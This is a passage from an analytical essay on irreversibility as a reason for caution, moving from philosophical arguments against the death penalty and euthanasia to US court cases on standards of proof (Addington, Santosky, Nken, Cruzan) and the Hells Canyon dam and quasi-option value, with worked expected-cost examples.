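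Cholbi argues that long imprisonment is also irrevocable by Yost's standard, or differs from execution only in degree. One example is the boxer Iwao Hakamada, whom a Japanese court sentenced to death in 1968. He left prison in 2014 as an old man, having apparently developed a psychotic illness in his cell. In Cholbi's view, control over his few remaining years is nothing like the control he would have had over a whole life. Hakamada's case is an imperfect example of long imprisonment because he spent those decades awaiting execution, which may have caused much of the harm. But someone who serves 45 years of an ordinary life sentence loses just as many years.

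A prisoner may also die before anyone discovers the mistake. According to a review of Yost's 2019 book *Against Capital Punishment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Yost replies that if an innocent man dies of a heart attack in his cell, nobody can remedy his punishment, but the punishment did not cause that, and the same thing could happen during a one-week sentence. An execution, by its nature, makes remedy impossible. Yost admits that some other punishments do too, such as years of solitary confinement broken only by torture, and he is willing to condemn them on the same grounds. The reviewer suspects that the argument applies to much more of American imprisonment than Yost acknowledges.

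Yost seems right that execution always leaves the victim with no control and that prison usually leaves some. But that is a narrower claim than "prison is revocable", and it gets weaker with every year served.

### The principle of remedy and the second wrong

Even if execution is irrevocable, a supporter can ask why that should rule it out. Retributivists, who believe that offenders should get the punishment they deserve, may think that some murderers deserve to die and that a state that abolishes the death penalty knowingly punishes them too little. Yost (2023), in *The Impermissibility of Execution*, says he is not sure that execution is wrong in itself. He relies instead on the principle of remedy, which requires legal institutions to fix their mistakes. He argues that a state that may not coerce people unjustly must also try to undo unjust coercion when it happens, or its commitment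 to avoiding such coercion means nothing.

*May We Execute Even the Worst Murderers?*, a 2024 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, contains his simplest statement of the next step. If punishing someone too much is as unjust as punishing him too little by the same amount, then punishing him too much in a way that nobody can remedy is worse than punishing him too little, because it adds a second wrong, the breach of the principle of remedy.

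This is a version of the stronger claim about irreversibility, that permanence matters even after one has counted all the harm. The difficulty is that nobody can have a duty to raise the dead, so the state does no wrong by failing to raise them. The second wrong has to lie in the execution itself, by which the state knowingly makes itself unable to do what it may turn out to owe. Similarly, a man who gives away all his money the day before a debt may fall due has done something wrong, even though he cannot be blamed the next day for not having it.

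A supporter of the death penalty could also reply that excessive leniency is often permanent too. If a murderer who deserved death dies of old age in prison, no court can correct that mistake. Yost can answer that the duty to remedy mistakes comes from the ban on unjust coercion, and that nobody has coerced the murderer too much. This answer works, but only if the principle requires remedies for unjust coercion rather than for every mistake.

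This matters only if a court might be wrong, and some murderers are plainly guilty. Robert Bowers killed eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 and admitted it. Yost replies that a court can be wrong about more than guilt. Psychiatrists at Bowers's trial disagreed about whether he had delusional schizophrenia, and Yost thinks the worst crimes most strongly suggest a disordered mind. He also argues that although some verdicts are beyond doubt, nobody can reliably tell at the time which ones they are, because corrupt laboratory staff hide what they do and the forensic tests that would reveal an error may not exist yet. He calls this higher-order uncertainty. The reviewer of his book finds it far-fetched to say that a trial of Hitler would have been uncertain in this way.

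Suppose that some uncertainty always remains. It still doesn't follow that a judge should always choose prison. Let *q* be her confidence that the offender deserves death, count wrongly sparing him as one unit of injustice, and count wrongly executing him as *k* units. Prison is the better choice when

*k* > *q*/(1 − *q*)

If the second wrong is as bad as the first, *k* is 2, which rules out execution only when her confidence is below two thirds. The jurist William Blackstone said it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That suggests a *k* of 10, which rules out execution below about 91%. At 99% confidence, execution is ruled out only if *k* exceeds 99. So adding a second wrong is not enough for Yost unless that wrong is very heavy, or unless remedy is a duty that a state may not trade against giving offenders what they deserve.

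In his 2023 chapter, Yost tries to avoid the weighing. He argues that when judges cannot tell which of two sentences fits the crime better, both are equally good candidates, and a liberal state must choose the one that intrudes less on a person's freedom. On its own, this rule would shrink every sentence, since a judge unsure between twelve years and ten would choose ten, then eight, then six. Yost says that the slide stops for prison sentences because officials can correct them later, and that nothing stops it for executions. But a judge who is 95% confident that death is the fitting sentence is not choosing between equally good candidates, even though she might be mistaken.

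### Irrevocability and the severity of death

Justice Brennan counted finality as part of what makes death so severe. Cholbi argues that this is a mistake. Even if death is the only irrevocable punishment, he says, its irrevocability is no reason to believe that it is the most severe punishment a decent society could consider, or that it is more severe than life in prison without release.

Cholbi asks the reader to compare a very bad but revocable harm with a much milder but irrevocable one. If somebody does revoke the first, the second turns out worse. But a harm is no milder for the person suffering it just because somebody could revoke it. Cholbi suspects that people confuse how bad a punishment is with whether a court is justified in imposing it. Because courts make mistakes, they may have good reason to avoid irrevocable punishments, even if being irrevocable does not make a punishment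 worse for the person who suffers it.

The case of a guilty prisoner suggests that the severity of an execution does not depend on whether it can be revoked. If a man committed the murder, there is no mistake to correct, so it makes no difference to him whether his punishment could be revoked if he were innocent. Yet his execution is surely as severe as an innocent man's. Permanence can add to the total harm by making it last longer, as lifelong blindness is worse than a day of it, but life in prison also lasts until death.

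Cholbi suggests that death may be an especially severe punishment because of the experience of waiting for it. Most people live reasonably well by keeping their own death out of mind, but a condemned prisoner cannot do this. He does not claim that this settles how death ranks against other punishments, but the reason would apply even if courts never made a mistake.

### Voluntary euthanasia

If the irrevocability argument is sound, it ought to apply to other deaths that a state permits. Quinlan (2016), in *Such is Life*, argued that the reasons Australians had accepted for abolishing the death penalty also counted against legalizing euthanasia. Sudarshan makes the claim more precise. His subject is active voluntary euthanasia, in which someone kills a patient who has asked to die, and he leaves aside the withdrawal of care. He restates the argument against execution in general terms:

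1. Execution is an irrevocable act, because nobody can compensate the person afterwards.
2. When fallible people carry out executions, there is always some chance that they are doing wrong.
3. So there is always some chance that they are irrevocably doing wrong.
4. People ought not to act in ways that carry such a chance.
5. So people ought not to carry out executions.

The irrevocability argument against execution can be made against euthanasia in the same terms. The counterpart of the innocent convict is a patient whose consent looks valid but is not. She may have a mental illness that keeps her from weighing the value of her life, or relatives who have made her feel like a burden. Doctors and officials look for such pressure but will sometimes miss it. Sudarshan says that the argument works against both practices or neither, without saying whether it is sound. This is awkward for people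 in Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands who rely on it to oppose executions while supporting their countries' euthanasia laws.

The patient's consent cannot directly settle whether euthanasia differs from execution, to which the convict has not consented, because the cases at issue are the ones in which the patient's consent is missing or invalid. A competent patient may accept the risk that her own request is a mistake, but she can't accept it for a frightened woman in the next ward. Sudarshan considers a different objection, that courts carry out executions whereas euthanasia is a private matter. He answers that public bodies regulate euthanasia too, and that in any case some individual has to give the injection.

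Consent is a more serious problem for the fourth premise. Sudarshan recognizes that a mere chance of irrevocable wrong gives only some reason not to act, and he describes two ways to make that reason decisive. The first is to assume that everything else is equal. That is at least arguable for executions, since life imprisonment also punishes murderers and keeps them away from the public. But the alternative to euthanasia is to refuse people who validly asked to die. A patient who spends her last two months in agony because officials wrongly doubted her consent will also be dead before anyone can compensate her. Both mistakes are irrevocable, so irrevocability is not a reason to risk one rather than the other.

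The second way uses Yost's idea that the state must choose the less invasive means. Sudarshan suggests that opponents of euthanasia could argue that better palliative care is less invasive than killing. That is right for a patient under hidden pressure, but granting a request the patient makes freely does not invade her liberty, and refusing it may. Yost's principle of remedy also rests on the wrong of unjust coercion, and a state does not coerce a patient by allowing a doctor to grant her request.

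So the symmetry holds for the general argument that Sudarshan sets out, but not for Yost's version. It should trouble anyone who opposes executions simply because a mistake would be permanent. The risk of failing to notice that a patient has been pressured is still a strong reason for careful checks on consent, including a second doctor and a waiting period.

### More procedure or no executions

Yost argues for abolition even in legal systems "as fair and rigorous as can be expected". Better lawyers and longer appeals reduce the number of wrongful executions, but they can't remedy those that still happen. If the state must be able to remedy its mistakes, no procedure before an execution can meet that requirement.

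Davis's restatement compares how likely a mistake is to be corrected under each penalty, so the result depends partly on legal procedure. In the United States, exonerations drop sharply once prisoners leave death row for a life sentence, and a defender of the death penalty could cite that drop. But a state can provide the same lawyers and hearings for a life sentence, which would be better than the present system by Davis's standard.

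The reviewer of Yost's book worries that the argument proves too much, because it would also seem to forbid police officers from shooting a man they take for an active gunman. They may have the wrong man and could not remedy the mistake, yet hardly anyone thinks they must never shoot. The best answer is a condition Yost attached to the argument in 2011, that a state should give up penalties it cannot correct "unless there are no other sufficiently similar penalties". A court with a convicted murderer in custody can imprison him instead. Officers facing a gunman in a crowded mall may have no reversible option that would protect anyone, and the most the state can do is train them well and restrict when they may fire.

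## Ending parental rights and life support

An execution is both the most severe and the most final penalty an American court can order, so capital cases rarely show whether severity or finality justifies the extra procedure. Civil cases are more useful. The US Supreme Court has had to decide how careful the government must be before it confines someone to a mental hospital, permanently ends a parent's rights, deports an immigrant or lets a hospital remove a feeding tube. All of these are grave, but officials can reverse some of them, and the justices have compared them on that point.

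### Psychiatric commitment and parental rights

Most of the comparisons concern the standard of proof, and American courts use three. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing evidence" lies between the two, and courts use it for fraud claims, among other things. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the standard divides the risk of error between the two sides. They share it about equally under a preponderance, while the criminal standard puts almost all of it on society.

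Frank Addington had been in Texas mental hospitals many times. After police arrested him in 1975 for threatening his mother, she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He accepted that he was ill but denied that he was dangerous, and argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough. The eight US Supreme Court justices who took part unanimously chose the middle standard, reasoning that a person who stands to lose far more than the state should not bear an equal share of the risk of error.

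One of the justices' reasons for stopping short of the criminal standard was that a wrongful commitment can be reversed. Doctors continue to observe the patient, and family and friends take an interest, which provides "continuous opportunities for an erroneous commitment to be corrected". The justices also reasoned that the state is not punishing the patient, and that a guilty person who goes free is better off, but someone with a serious illness who leaves hospital untreated may not be. They also thought psychiatrists are so rarely certain that the criminal standard might block treatment for many people who need it.

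Reversibility alone can't explain the difference, because criminal defendants get the highest standard of proof even though prisoners can also win release. The justices' point is better understood as being about who is likely to notice a mistake. A patient on a ward sees doctors regularly, while most people convicted of felonies never have a lawyer again. But the justices cited no evidence of how often those doctors catch a wrongful commitment.

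The U.S. Supreme Court later held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough for states to commit someone acquitted of a crime by reason of insanity. It thought such cases carried less danger of confining someone who was merely eccentric. It also noted that anyone who had recovered could seek release at a hearing within 50 days.

Three years after *Addington*, the justices considered a loss they thought was permanent. Officials in Ulster County, New York, had taken Tina Santosky from her parents in 1973 after signs of neglect, and her brother John about ten months later. A third child, Jed, was born the day John was taken, and officials moved Jed to a foster home when he was three days old. In 1978 the county asked a family court to end the parents' rights in all three children, which would mean they could never again visit, contact or regain custody of them. The couple later had two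 more children, whom the state left at home. The county's lawyer, when asked, agreed that the parents were unfit to raise the older three but not the younger two.

New York required only a preponderance of the evidence to find that parents had permanently neglected a child, although it required clear and convincing evidence of a traffic offense. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence before a state ends parental rights. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the certainty required depends partly on what the person stands to lose and on "the permanency of the threatened loss". He wrote that psychiatric commitment, deportation, loss of citizenship and juvenile delinquency findings were serious but to some degree reversible, while few state actions were "both so severe and so irreversible"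 as ending parental rights.

New York did allow parents to ask a court to reopen such an order because of fraud or new evidence. But the county's lawyer conceded that nobody had ever used this procedure to set aside a finding of permanent neglect, and Blackmun treated the loss as irrevocable. That seems right, because a remedy that no parent has ever obtained should count for very little.

Blackmun treated permanence as separate from severity, but it is hard to see how this affected the standard he chose. Clear and convincing evidence was already the rule for commitment, deportation and loss of citizenship, all of which he had just called reversible. A finding of juvenile delinquency, which he also called reversible, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If permanence had raised the standard, the Santoskys would have received more protection than Frank Addington, but they received the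 same.

The majority considered the criminal standard. Congress had adopted it in 1978 for Native American families, reasoning that losing a child is at least as great a penalty as a criminal one. But family courts have to judge matters that are hard to prove to near certainty, such as whether a parent lacks affection for a child. Blackmun thought a legislature could reasonably fear that such a high standard would keep neglected children from being adopted, and he left each state free to choose whether to require it.

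The permanence of ending parental rights therefore had to be weighed against the harm of wrongly refusing to end them. Blackmun described the result of a wrongful refusal as "an uneasy status quo". The child would already be in foster care, and a judge could keep him there. The state could also try again, as it did with the Santoskys, whose rights it had first tried to end in 1976. Parents whose rights were ended had no similar second chance. Even so, Tina had been away from home for more than five years when the family court ruled in 1979, and no later ruling could restore that time.

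### How sure a court should be

A short formula shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a court believes with probability *p* that the grounds for acting exist, for example that the parents really are unfit. Let *W* be the cost of acting wrongly and *R* the cost of wrongly refraining. If the court acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*, and if it refrains, the expected cost is *pR*. Acting is the better choice when *p* is above

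*p*\* = *W*/(*W* + *R*)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, *p*\* is 0.50, which matches the preponderance standard. When acting wrongly is ten times as bad, which is one way to read Blackstone's ratio, *p*\* is about 0.91. The last section's test for a judge choosing between death and prison is the same formula, with *k* as the ratio of *W* to *R*.

Suppose that a wrongful decision to act causes a loss of 80, and that *R* is 20. If nobody can remedy the loss, *W* is 80 and the court should be at least 80% sure before acting. If officials later find three quarters of the mistakes and restore four fifths of the loss each time, the initial loss is still 80, but they recover 60% of it on average. *W* then falls to 32 and *p*\* to 32/52, or about 0.62.

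As in the earlier example of an agency paying for a second review, irreversibility changes the right procedure here only by raising the expected loss. Anyone who believes permanence matters in itself has to increase *W* to reflect that, and neither *Addington* nor *Santosky* contains an argument for doing so.

The harm from refraining must also be counted after any remedies. If a county that loses its case can bring it again and so avoid half of the harm, *R* falls from 20 to 10 and *p*\* rises to 0.89. The standard therefore depends on how the two mistakes compare after people have done what they can to repair each one, so knowing only that one is permanent is not enough to set it.

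Judges can't put numbers on any of this with much confidence, and they don't know how precisely jurors follow a standard of proof. Chief Justice Warren Burger admitted in *Addington* that no study had directly tested whether jurors understand the differences between the three standards. He still thought a higher standard might impress on jurors how serious the decision was, which could make them more careful as well as more reluctant to act.

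### Deportation and irreparable harm

Judges also have to decide what should happen while a case is pending. If the government acts before the court rules, the ruling may come too late to help. A court can prevent this with a preliminary injunction or with a stay, which suspends an official order while a court reviews it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009) lists four questions for a judge considering a stay:

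- Has the applicant made a strong showing that he is likely to win?
- Will he suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
- Would a stay substantially injure anyone else involved?
- Where does the public interest lie?

The first two factors matter most, and the test for a stay overlaps heavily with the test for a preliminary injunction. A possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, and even a person who proves irreparable harm has no right to a stay.

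Sunstein describes a general principle for irreversible harm of accepting some loss to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. A preliminary injunction fits this description, since the other side loses something by waiting and the new information is whatever comes out at the full hearing. Courts are in a better position than most people who delay a decision, because they can be fairly sure that the hearing will take place.

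Permanence was a reason to make New York prove more before it could act against the Santoskys. Irreparable harm can also let a person temporarily stop the government before he has fully proved his own case. The government argued for a stricter rule in deportation cases, under which an immigrant would get a stay only with clear and convincing evidence that the deportation was illegal. The justices rejected this rule because a judge would in effect have to decide the case before pausing the deportation to consider it.

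Jean Marc Nken came to the United States from Cameroon in 2001 and applied for asylum, saying that the authorities had persecuted him for joining protests. An immigration judge did not believe him. On his third attempt to reopen the case, he argued that changes in Cameroon had made persecution more likely, and he asked an appeals court to stop his deportation while it considered his case. The Supreme Court agreed with him about the test for granting such a request, but rejected the argument, accepted by several lower courts, that deportation always causes irreparable harm. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that deportation is a serious burden but "not categorically irreparable", because people who win their cases can return and recover their immigration status.

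Roberts relied on a change that Congress had made in 1996. Until then, federal appeals courts lost the power to review a deportation once the person had left the country, so most people who appealed got an automatic stay. The 1996 law allowed appeals to continue from abroad and abolished the automatic stay. Deportation was no less severe after the change, but a court could now correct a mistake afterwards. This is close to a test of how irreversibility affects safeguards when severity is held fixed, although Congress also wanted faster deportations and might have abolished the stay for that reason alone.

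The argument depends on whether people who win their cases actually get back. Roberts relied on the government's brief, which claimed that it was official "policy and practice" to help them return. After a judge in another case ordered the release of the emails behind that claim, the Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government before the Supreme Court, wrote to the justices to correct it. There had been no established procedure, and officials handled requests case by case. They would probably not bring someone back if further hearings could go ahead without him. Those who did return paid for their own travel and could go straight back into detention. Some people who had won in court had met "significant impediments" in returning.

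The Office still held that the Court was right about what the government could do for people who won, but said it was no longer confident that the process had worked as consistently as its brief implied. Morawetz's *Convenient Facts* (2013) is harsher, concluding that the statement matched neither the emails nor what the agencies did. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, had by then issued a written policy, *Facilitating the Return to the United States of Certain Lawfully Removed Aliens*. It promises help such as a letter that lets the person board a flight, but not necessarily the fare. According to the National Immigrant Justice Center's *Nken v. Holder* page, the center and its allies asked the justices in May 2012 to remove the references to the supposed policy from their opinion.

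Using the invented numbers from the threshold formula, suppose courts identify three quarters of wrongful deportations, but only half of the people who win their cases manage to return. The remedy then recovers 30% of the loss, rather than the 60% it would recover if they all returned. *W* is 56, and *p*\* is about 0.74, closer to the threshold for a permanent loss than to the one for a reliable remedy. Judges who lower a safeguard because a loss is reversible should therefore ask for evidence that people reverse it in practice.

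Some deportations are still permanent. If Nken was right about the danger he faced in Cameroon, he might have died there before he could win his appeal. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote separately that an applicant must show a particular irreparable harm beyond deportation itself, and that danger could qualify. The question became moot for Nken when the government agreed not to deport him while the appeals court considered his case.

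### Nancy Cruzan's feeding tube

Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in Jasper County, Missouri, on the night of January 11, 1983. Paramedics restarted her heart and breathing, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. Brain damage is generally permanent after 6. She was left in a persistent vegetative state, in which a person has reflexes but shows no significant sign of awareness. She could breathe without a machine, and medical experts thought she might live another thirty years with a feeding tube. Once it was clear that she had virtually no chance of recovering her mental faculties, her parents asked the hospital to remove the tube. Staff refused to do so without court approval.

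About a year before the crash, Cruzan had told a housemate that she would not want to live if she could not be at least "halfway normal". The housemate remembered a serious conversation of about half an hour. A trial judge accepted this as evidence of what Cruzan would have wanted and allowed her parents to have the tube removed. The Missouri Supreme Court reversed the decision, calling Cruzan's remarks unreliable. It said that, without a formal living will, the family needed clear and convincing evidence of her wishes.

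In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence, though they did not say that every state must. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who had dissented in *Santosky*, cited it as a case in which finality helped to justify a higher standard. Blackmun, who had written the *Santosky* opinion, dissented.

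Rehnquist argued that a wrongful withdrawal of treatment "is not susceptible of correction", while wrongly keeping the tube in place preserves the status quo and leaves some chance that the mistake "will eventually be corrected or its impact mitigated". Medicine may advance, new evidence of the patient's wishes may turn up, the law may change, or the patient may die despite the treatment.

Some of the four possibilities support his argument better than others. New evidence or a new law could lead a court to stop the treatment, which would end the wrong. A medical advance would matter if it gave the patient a life she would have wanted. But if she died with the tube in place, her death would not correct the error, because the unwanted treatment would have continued for the rest of her life.

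Brennan, in dissent, thought Rehnquist had described the mistakes from the wrong perspective. "From the point of view of the patient," he wrote, "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable." A person kept alive against her wishes remains in a condition she wanted to avoid, while her family suffers and the memory she leaves behind becomes more distorted. A court that later grants her wish can't undo these harms.

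Rehnquist is right that a court can still stop treatment that was wrongly continued but can do nothing for a patient who has died. Brennan is also right that nobody can restore the lost years, so stopping the treatment is only a partial remedy. Whether the difference between the two mistakes justifies Missouri's rule depends on how much of the loss a later decision would prevent. If each mistake causes a loss of 80 and neither has a remedy, *p*\* is 0.50 and a preponderance is enough. For *p*\* to reach 0.80, later decisions would have to prevent three quarters of the loss from wrongly continuing treatment, reducing *R* from 80 to 20.

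Brennan doubted that later decisions would save much. He called the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible", and wrote that so much of Cruzan's brain had turned to fluid that only a brain transplant could restore consciousness. He seems too dismissive about the evidence, since another friend might have remembered a similar conversation and come forward. But that could easily have taken years, and only an early discovery would have prevented most of the loss.

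Cruzan was apparently unaware of her surroundings, so she may not have experienced either the years on the tube or her own death as a loss. If either mistake harmed her, it did so mainly by going against what she had wanted when she could still want things, much as Pitcher thought events after death can harm the person who was once alive. On that view the two losses are close to equal, and Brennan has the better argument. But a patient who might recover, or whose doctors may have the diagnosis wrong, could lose years of conscious life. *W* would then be much larger than *R*, and a higher standard would make sense. Rehnquist's argument is therefore stronger for patients with doubtful diagnoses than for Cruzan.

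Brennan also objected to the phrase "status quo". Without Missouri's intervention, he wrote, the natural result of the accident and the family's decision would have followed. The tube counts as the status quo only if one has already accepted the state's right to keep it there. The formula does not depend on which option is called the status quo. A court that requires 80% confidence that Cruzan would want to stop is treating a 20% chance that she would want to continue as enough to continue, and it has to justify that by comparing how bad each mistake would be.

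### Better evidence and the decision to start treatment

The higher standard protected a person from the government in *Addington* and *Santosky*, but in *Cruzan* it worked against a family who said they were carrying out a patient's wishes. Rehnquist saw no reason to protect an interest less because the government was the one defending it. Brennan replied that Missouri had no legitimate interest in prolonging the patient's life against her will, and that until a court knew what she wanted, the state could insist only on determining her wishes accurately.

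Brennan argued that Missouri's rule failed by that measure. Cruzan's family had to produce clear and convincing evidence of specific statements about treatment, but nobody had to produce any evidence that she would want to continue. He preferred to rely on a guardian ad litem, someone a court appoints to represent a person who can't speak for herself. The guardian can interview relatives, friends, clergy and doctors, and look for conflicts of interest. This can bring the court more evidence, while a higher standard gives it a reason to discount the evidence it has. Cruzan's guardian had agreed with her parents that stopping the feeding was in her interest, and had appealed only because no Missouri court had decided such a case before.

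When wrongly withdrawing life support and wrongly refusing to withdraw it are both permanent mistakes, there is good reason to choose among safeguards more carefully. A higher standard of proof mostly replaces wrongful withdrawals with wrongful refusals, while further investigation can reduce both. The main drawback of further investigation is that a patient who wanted to stop treatment stays on life support in the meantime.

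Brennan's last worry was about patients at the beginning of treatment. Doctors often try drastic measures when there is the slightest chance of recovery, because they expect to be able to stop if the measures fail. A presidential commission had warned in 1982 that staff who expect a treatment to be hard to stop may never start it, and a New Jersey court thought that families might let a patient die too soon for the same reason. Surgeons had put in Cruzan's tube with the consent of her then husband, to make feeding easier and help her recover. If he had known that it might stay there for thirty years, he would have had to weigh that before anyone knew whether she would wake up.

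## A dam in a wild canyon and the value of waiting

A judge who halts a deportation until the appeal is over accepts a short delay so that the decision can be better informed. Economists have worked out when such a delay is worthwhile. Some of their best-known work followed a long fight over a dam in Hells Canyon, a deep gorge on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon.

### The Hells Canyon dispute

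In 1955 the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams in the United States, allowed Idaho Power, a private utility, to build three dams in the canyon. The company had applied eight years earlier, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Its claim to one of the sites came from a small, largely abandoned power plant it owned beside the river (Ewert, 2016). Other developers wanted the next stretch downstream, where a dam would have backed up the river for more than 50 miles.

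The main contender was Pacific Northwest Power, a consortium of four private companies. According to Time's *Power*, it planned a 670-foot dam costing $257 million at a site called High Mountain Sheep and had spent nine years seeking approval. A group of 16 public utilities made a competing offer, and Interior Secretary Stewart Udall wanted the federal government to build the dam itself. In 1964 the commission chose the consortium by three votes to two. Time reported that the commission ruled out another site because a dam there would have killed more migrating salmon and steelhead.

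Officials had already made a case for waiting. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Recommends Against Immediate Power License on Middle Snake* (1960) summarizes a letter advising the commission that no dam would be needed at either site for some years. A proposed treaty with Canada would allow other large hydroelectric projects on the Columbia River system, so the Snake River dams could wait while work continued on the fishery problem.

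In June 1967 the Supreme Court overturned the license. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Udall v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1967), the commission had not adequately considered whether the federal government should develop the site instead. Justice William O. Douglas also urged it to investigate the environmental consequences. Bailey (2017) notes that the ruling stopped the dam only temporarily, and the private and public rivals joined forces to apply again. But nobody built the dam, and the canyon is now a national recreation area.

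### What the canyon and the dam were worth

John Krutilla, an economist at the research organization Resources for the Future, testified at the new hearings. In *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) argued that the dam would lose value over time and the canyon would gain value.

A kilowatt-hour is equally useful to a household whether it comes from falling water, coal or a nuclear reactor. The dam was therefore worth only what it saved over the cheapest alternative, and the cost of power from fuel-burning plants had been falling by about 4.5% a year for two decades. But nobody can make another Hells Canyon, and more Americans would want to visit it as the population grew and became richer.

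In simplified form, suppose the canyon provides benefits of *b* in its first year, which then grow at a rate *a*, and that *i* is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less. The benefits in year *t* are then worth this much today:

*b*(1 + *a*)ᵗ/(1 + *i*)ᵗ

The dam's benefits shrink at a rate *r* as other power gets cheaper, so they are worth

*b*/[(1 + *r*)ᵗ(1 + *i*)ᵗ]

Growth in the canyon's value offsets some or all of the discounting of its future benefits, while progress in other power plants reduces the dam's future benefits, as a higher discount rate would.

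Krutilla and Cicchetti put the dam's net benefits at $13.8 million in present value, assuming a 9% discount rate and technical progress of 4% a year. On their preferred forecast of growth, the canyon would match that if it provided about $80,000 of benefits in its first year. They counted $895,000 of first-year benefits, nearly half of it from 84,000 days of recreation on and beside the river, valued at $5 each. Under other assumptions, the required figure ranged from about $40,000 to $147,000, still well below $895,000. A traditional analysis would have compared the $895,000 with the dam's average annual benefits of $2.9 million and clearly favored the dam.

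The result depends heavily on the forecast growth in the canyon's value. Without growth, the canyon would have needed to be worth about $1.24 million a year (9% of $13.8 million) to match the dam, and its value would have fallen short. The later decades matter to the decision because the dam is permanent. If the government could remove it at any time, building it would mean giving up the canyon only in the early years, when the canyon was worth least.

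Nobody in 1970 knew how many people would want to visit a wild river in 2000. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed the canyon's option value among the losses they had not measured. They didn't estimate it because their comparison already favored preserving the canyon without it.

### Building now or waiting for the answer

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how uncertainty should affect such a decision. In their model, a decision-maker can develop the land today, or leave it alone and choose again later, when she may know more. If she develops it today, she cannot undo that later.

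Suppose a dam built now would earn 4 units immediately. Later it will bring either a further 10 units, with probability 0.6, or a loss of 12, with probability 0.4, depending on how much people turn out to value the canyon. A dam built later would miss the first 4 units but would otherwise be worth the same. Assume for now that the decision-maker is sure to learn which it will be before her second choice, and ignore discounting.

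| Choice | If the news is good (0.6) | If the news is bad (0.4) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build a permanent dam now | 14 | −8 | 5.2 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Build now a dam that she can remove free of charge | 14 | 4 | 10 |

If the dam is permanent, she should wait, because giving up the 4 units lets her avoid the bad outcome. If she can remove the dam at no cost, she should build at once, collect the 4 units, and take it down if the news is bad. The harm is equally severe in both cases, 12 units if the dam stays up after bad news, so only the difference in reversibility can explain why the right decision changes.

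Building at once can be the better choice even if removing the dam is costly. If removal costs *c*, building at once is worth 10 − 0.4*c*, which beats waiting as long as *c* is below 10. She should therefore wait only if removal would cost nearly as much as the 12 units of harm it prevents. An official who hears that a project would be "very expensive to undo" still needs to compare that expense with the harm of leaving the project in place.

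Irreversibility also affects how much she needs to know before she decides. Let *p* be the probability of bad news. A permanent dam built now is worth 14 − 22*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*, so waiting is better when *p* is above one third. A removable dam is worth 14 − 10*p*, which is always 4 more than waiting. If experts disagree about whether *p* is 20% or 50%, they have no reason to delay a removable dam, but they need to settle the disagreement before anyone builds a permanent one. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for an independent review of the estimate, even if the review takes no extra time.

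### Quasi-option value

Economists call the benefit of learning before an irreversible choice quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as how much more waiting is worth to someone who expects to learn than to someone who does not. In the example, waiting is worth 6 with learning. Without learning, she would still build the dam in the second period, for an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. The quasi-option value is therefore 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, which equals the 12 units of harm that learning lets her avoid times the 0.4 chance of that harm.

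She has to weigh this 4.8 against the 4 units the dam would earn in the first period if she built at once. Since 4.8 is more than 4, she should wait. Traeger writes the same test differently. He calls the remaining 1.2 the simple option value, which is the value of being able to build later even without new information. She should wait if the two option values together (4.8 + 1.2 = 6) exceed the net present value of building now rather than never (5.2).

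A positive quasi-option value is not by itself a reason to wait. If the dam earned 5 units in the first period, the quasi-option value would still be 4.8, but building at once would be worth 6.2 and she should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher expected such cases. They wrote that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which are then weighed against its costs as usual. When the economist A. M. Freeman appeared to argue in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had confused it with the net advantage of waiting. That advantage is only 0.8 in the original example, which is also the most she should pay for a study that would settle the question.

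Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied how companies time their investments, defined option value in a way that gives 0.8 here. The two literatures developed separately, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how their concepts are related. Anyone who reads that a delay has an "option value" of 4.8 or 0.8 needs to know which definition the writer used, because only the 0.8 measures the gain from choosing to wait.

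The woman deciding about the dam doesn't wait because she dislikes risk; she cares only about averages. By contrast, a homeowner in Stone (2001), *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, might pay $250 a year to get rid of a fire risk that costs her $200 a year on average, because she would rather not gamble. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that waiting doesn't depend on disliking risk, using a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk. At the dam, such a planner would value the later period at 1.2, add the 4 units from the first period and start building.

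### How much she can expect to learn

Now suppose she is no longer certain to get an answer, but has a chance *q* of learning in time and otherwise learns nothing. Waiting is then worth 1.2 + 4.8*q*, which exceeds the 5.2 from building now only if *q* is above about 83%. Many researchers would hesitate to promise even an 80% chance of an answer, and at 80% she should still build.

If *q* is zero, irreversibility makes no difference. She would build the dam whether it was permanent or removable, for an average of 5.2 either way, because without news she would never have a reason to remove it. In general, being able to remove the dam for free adds 4.8*q* to the value of building it.

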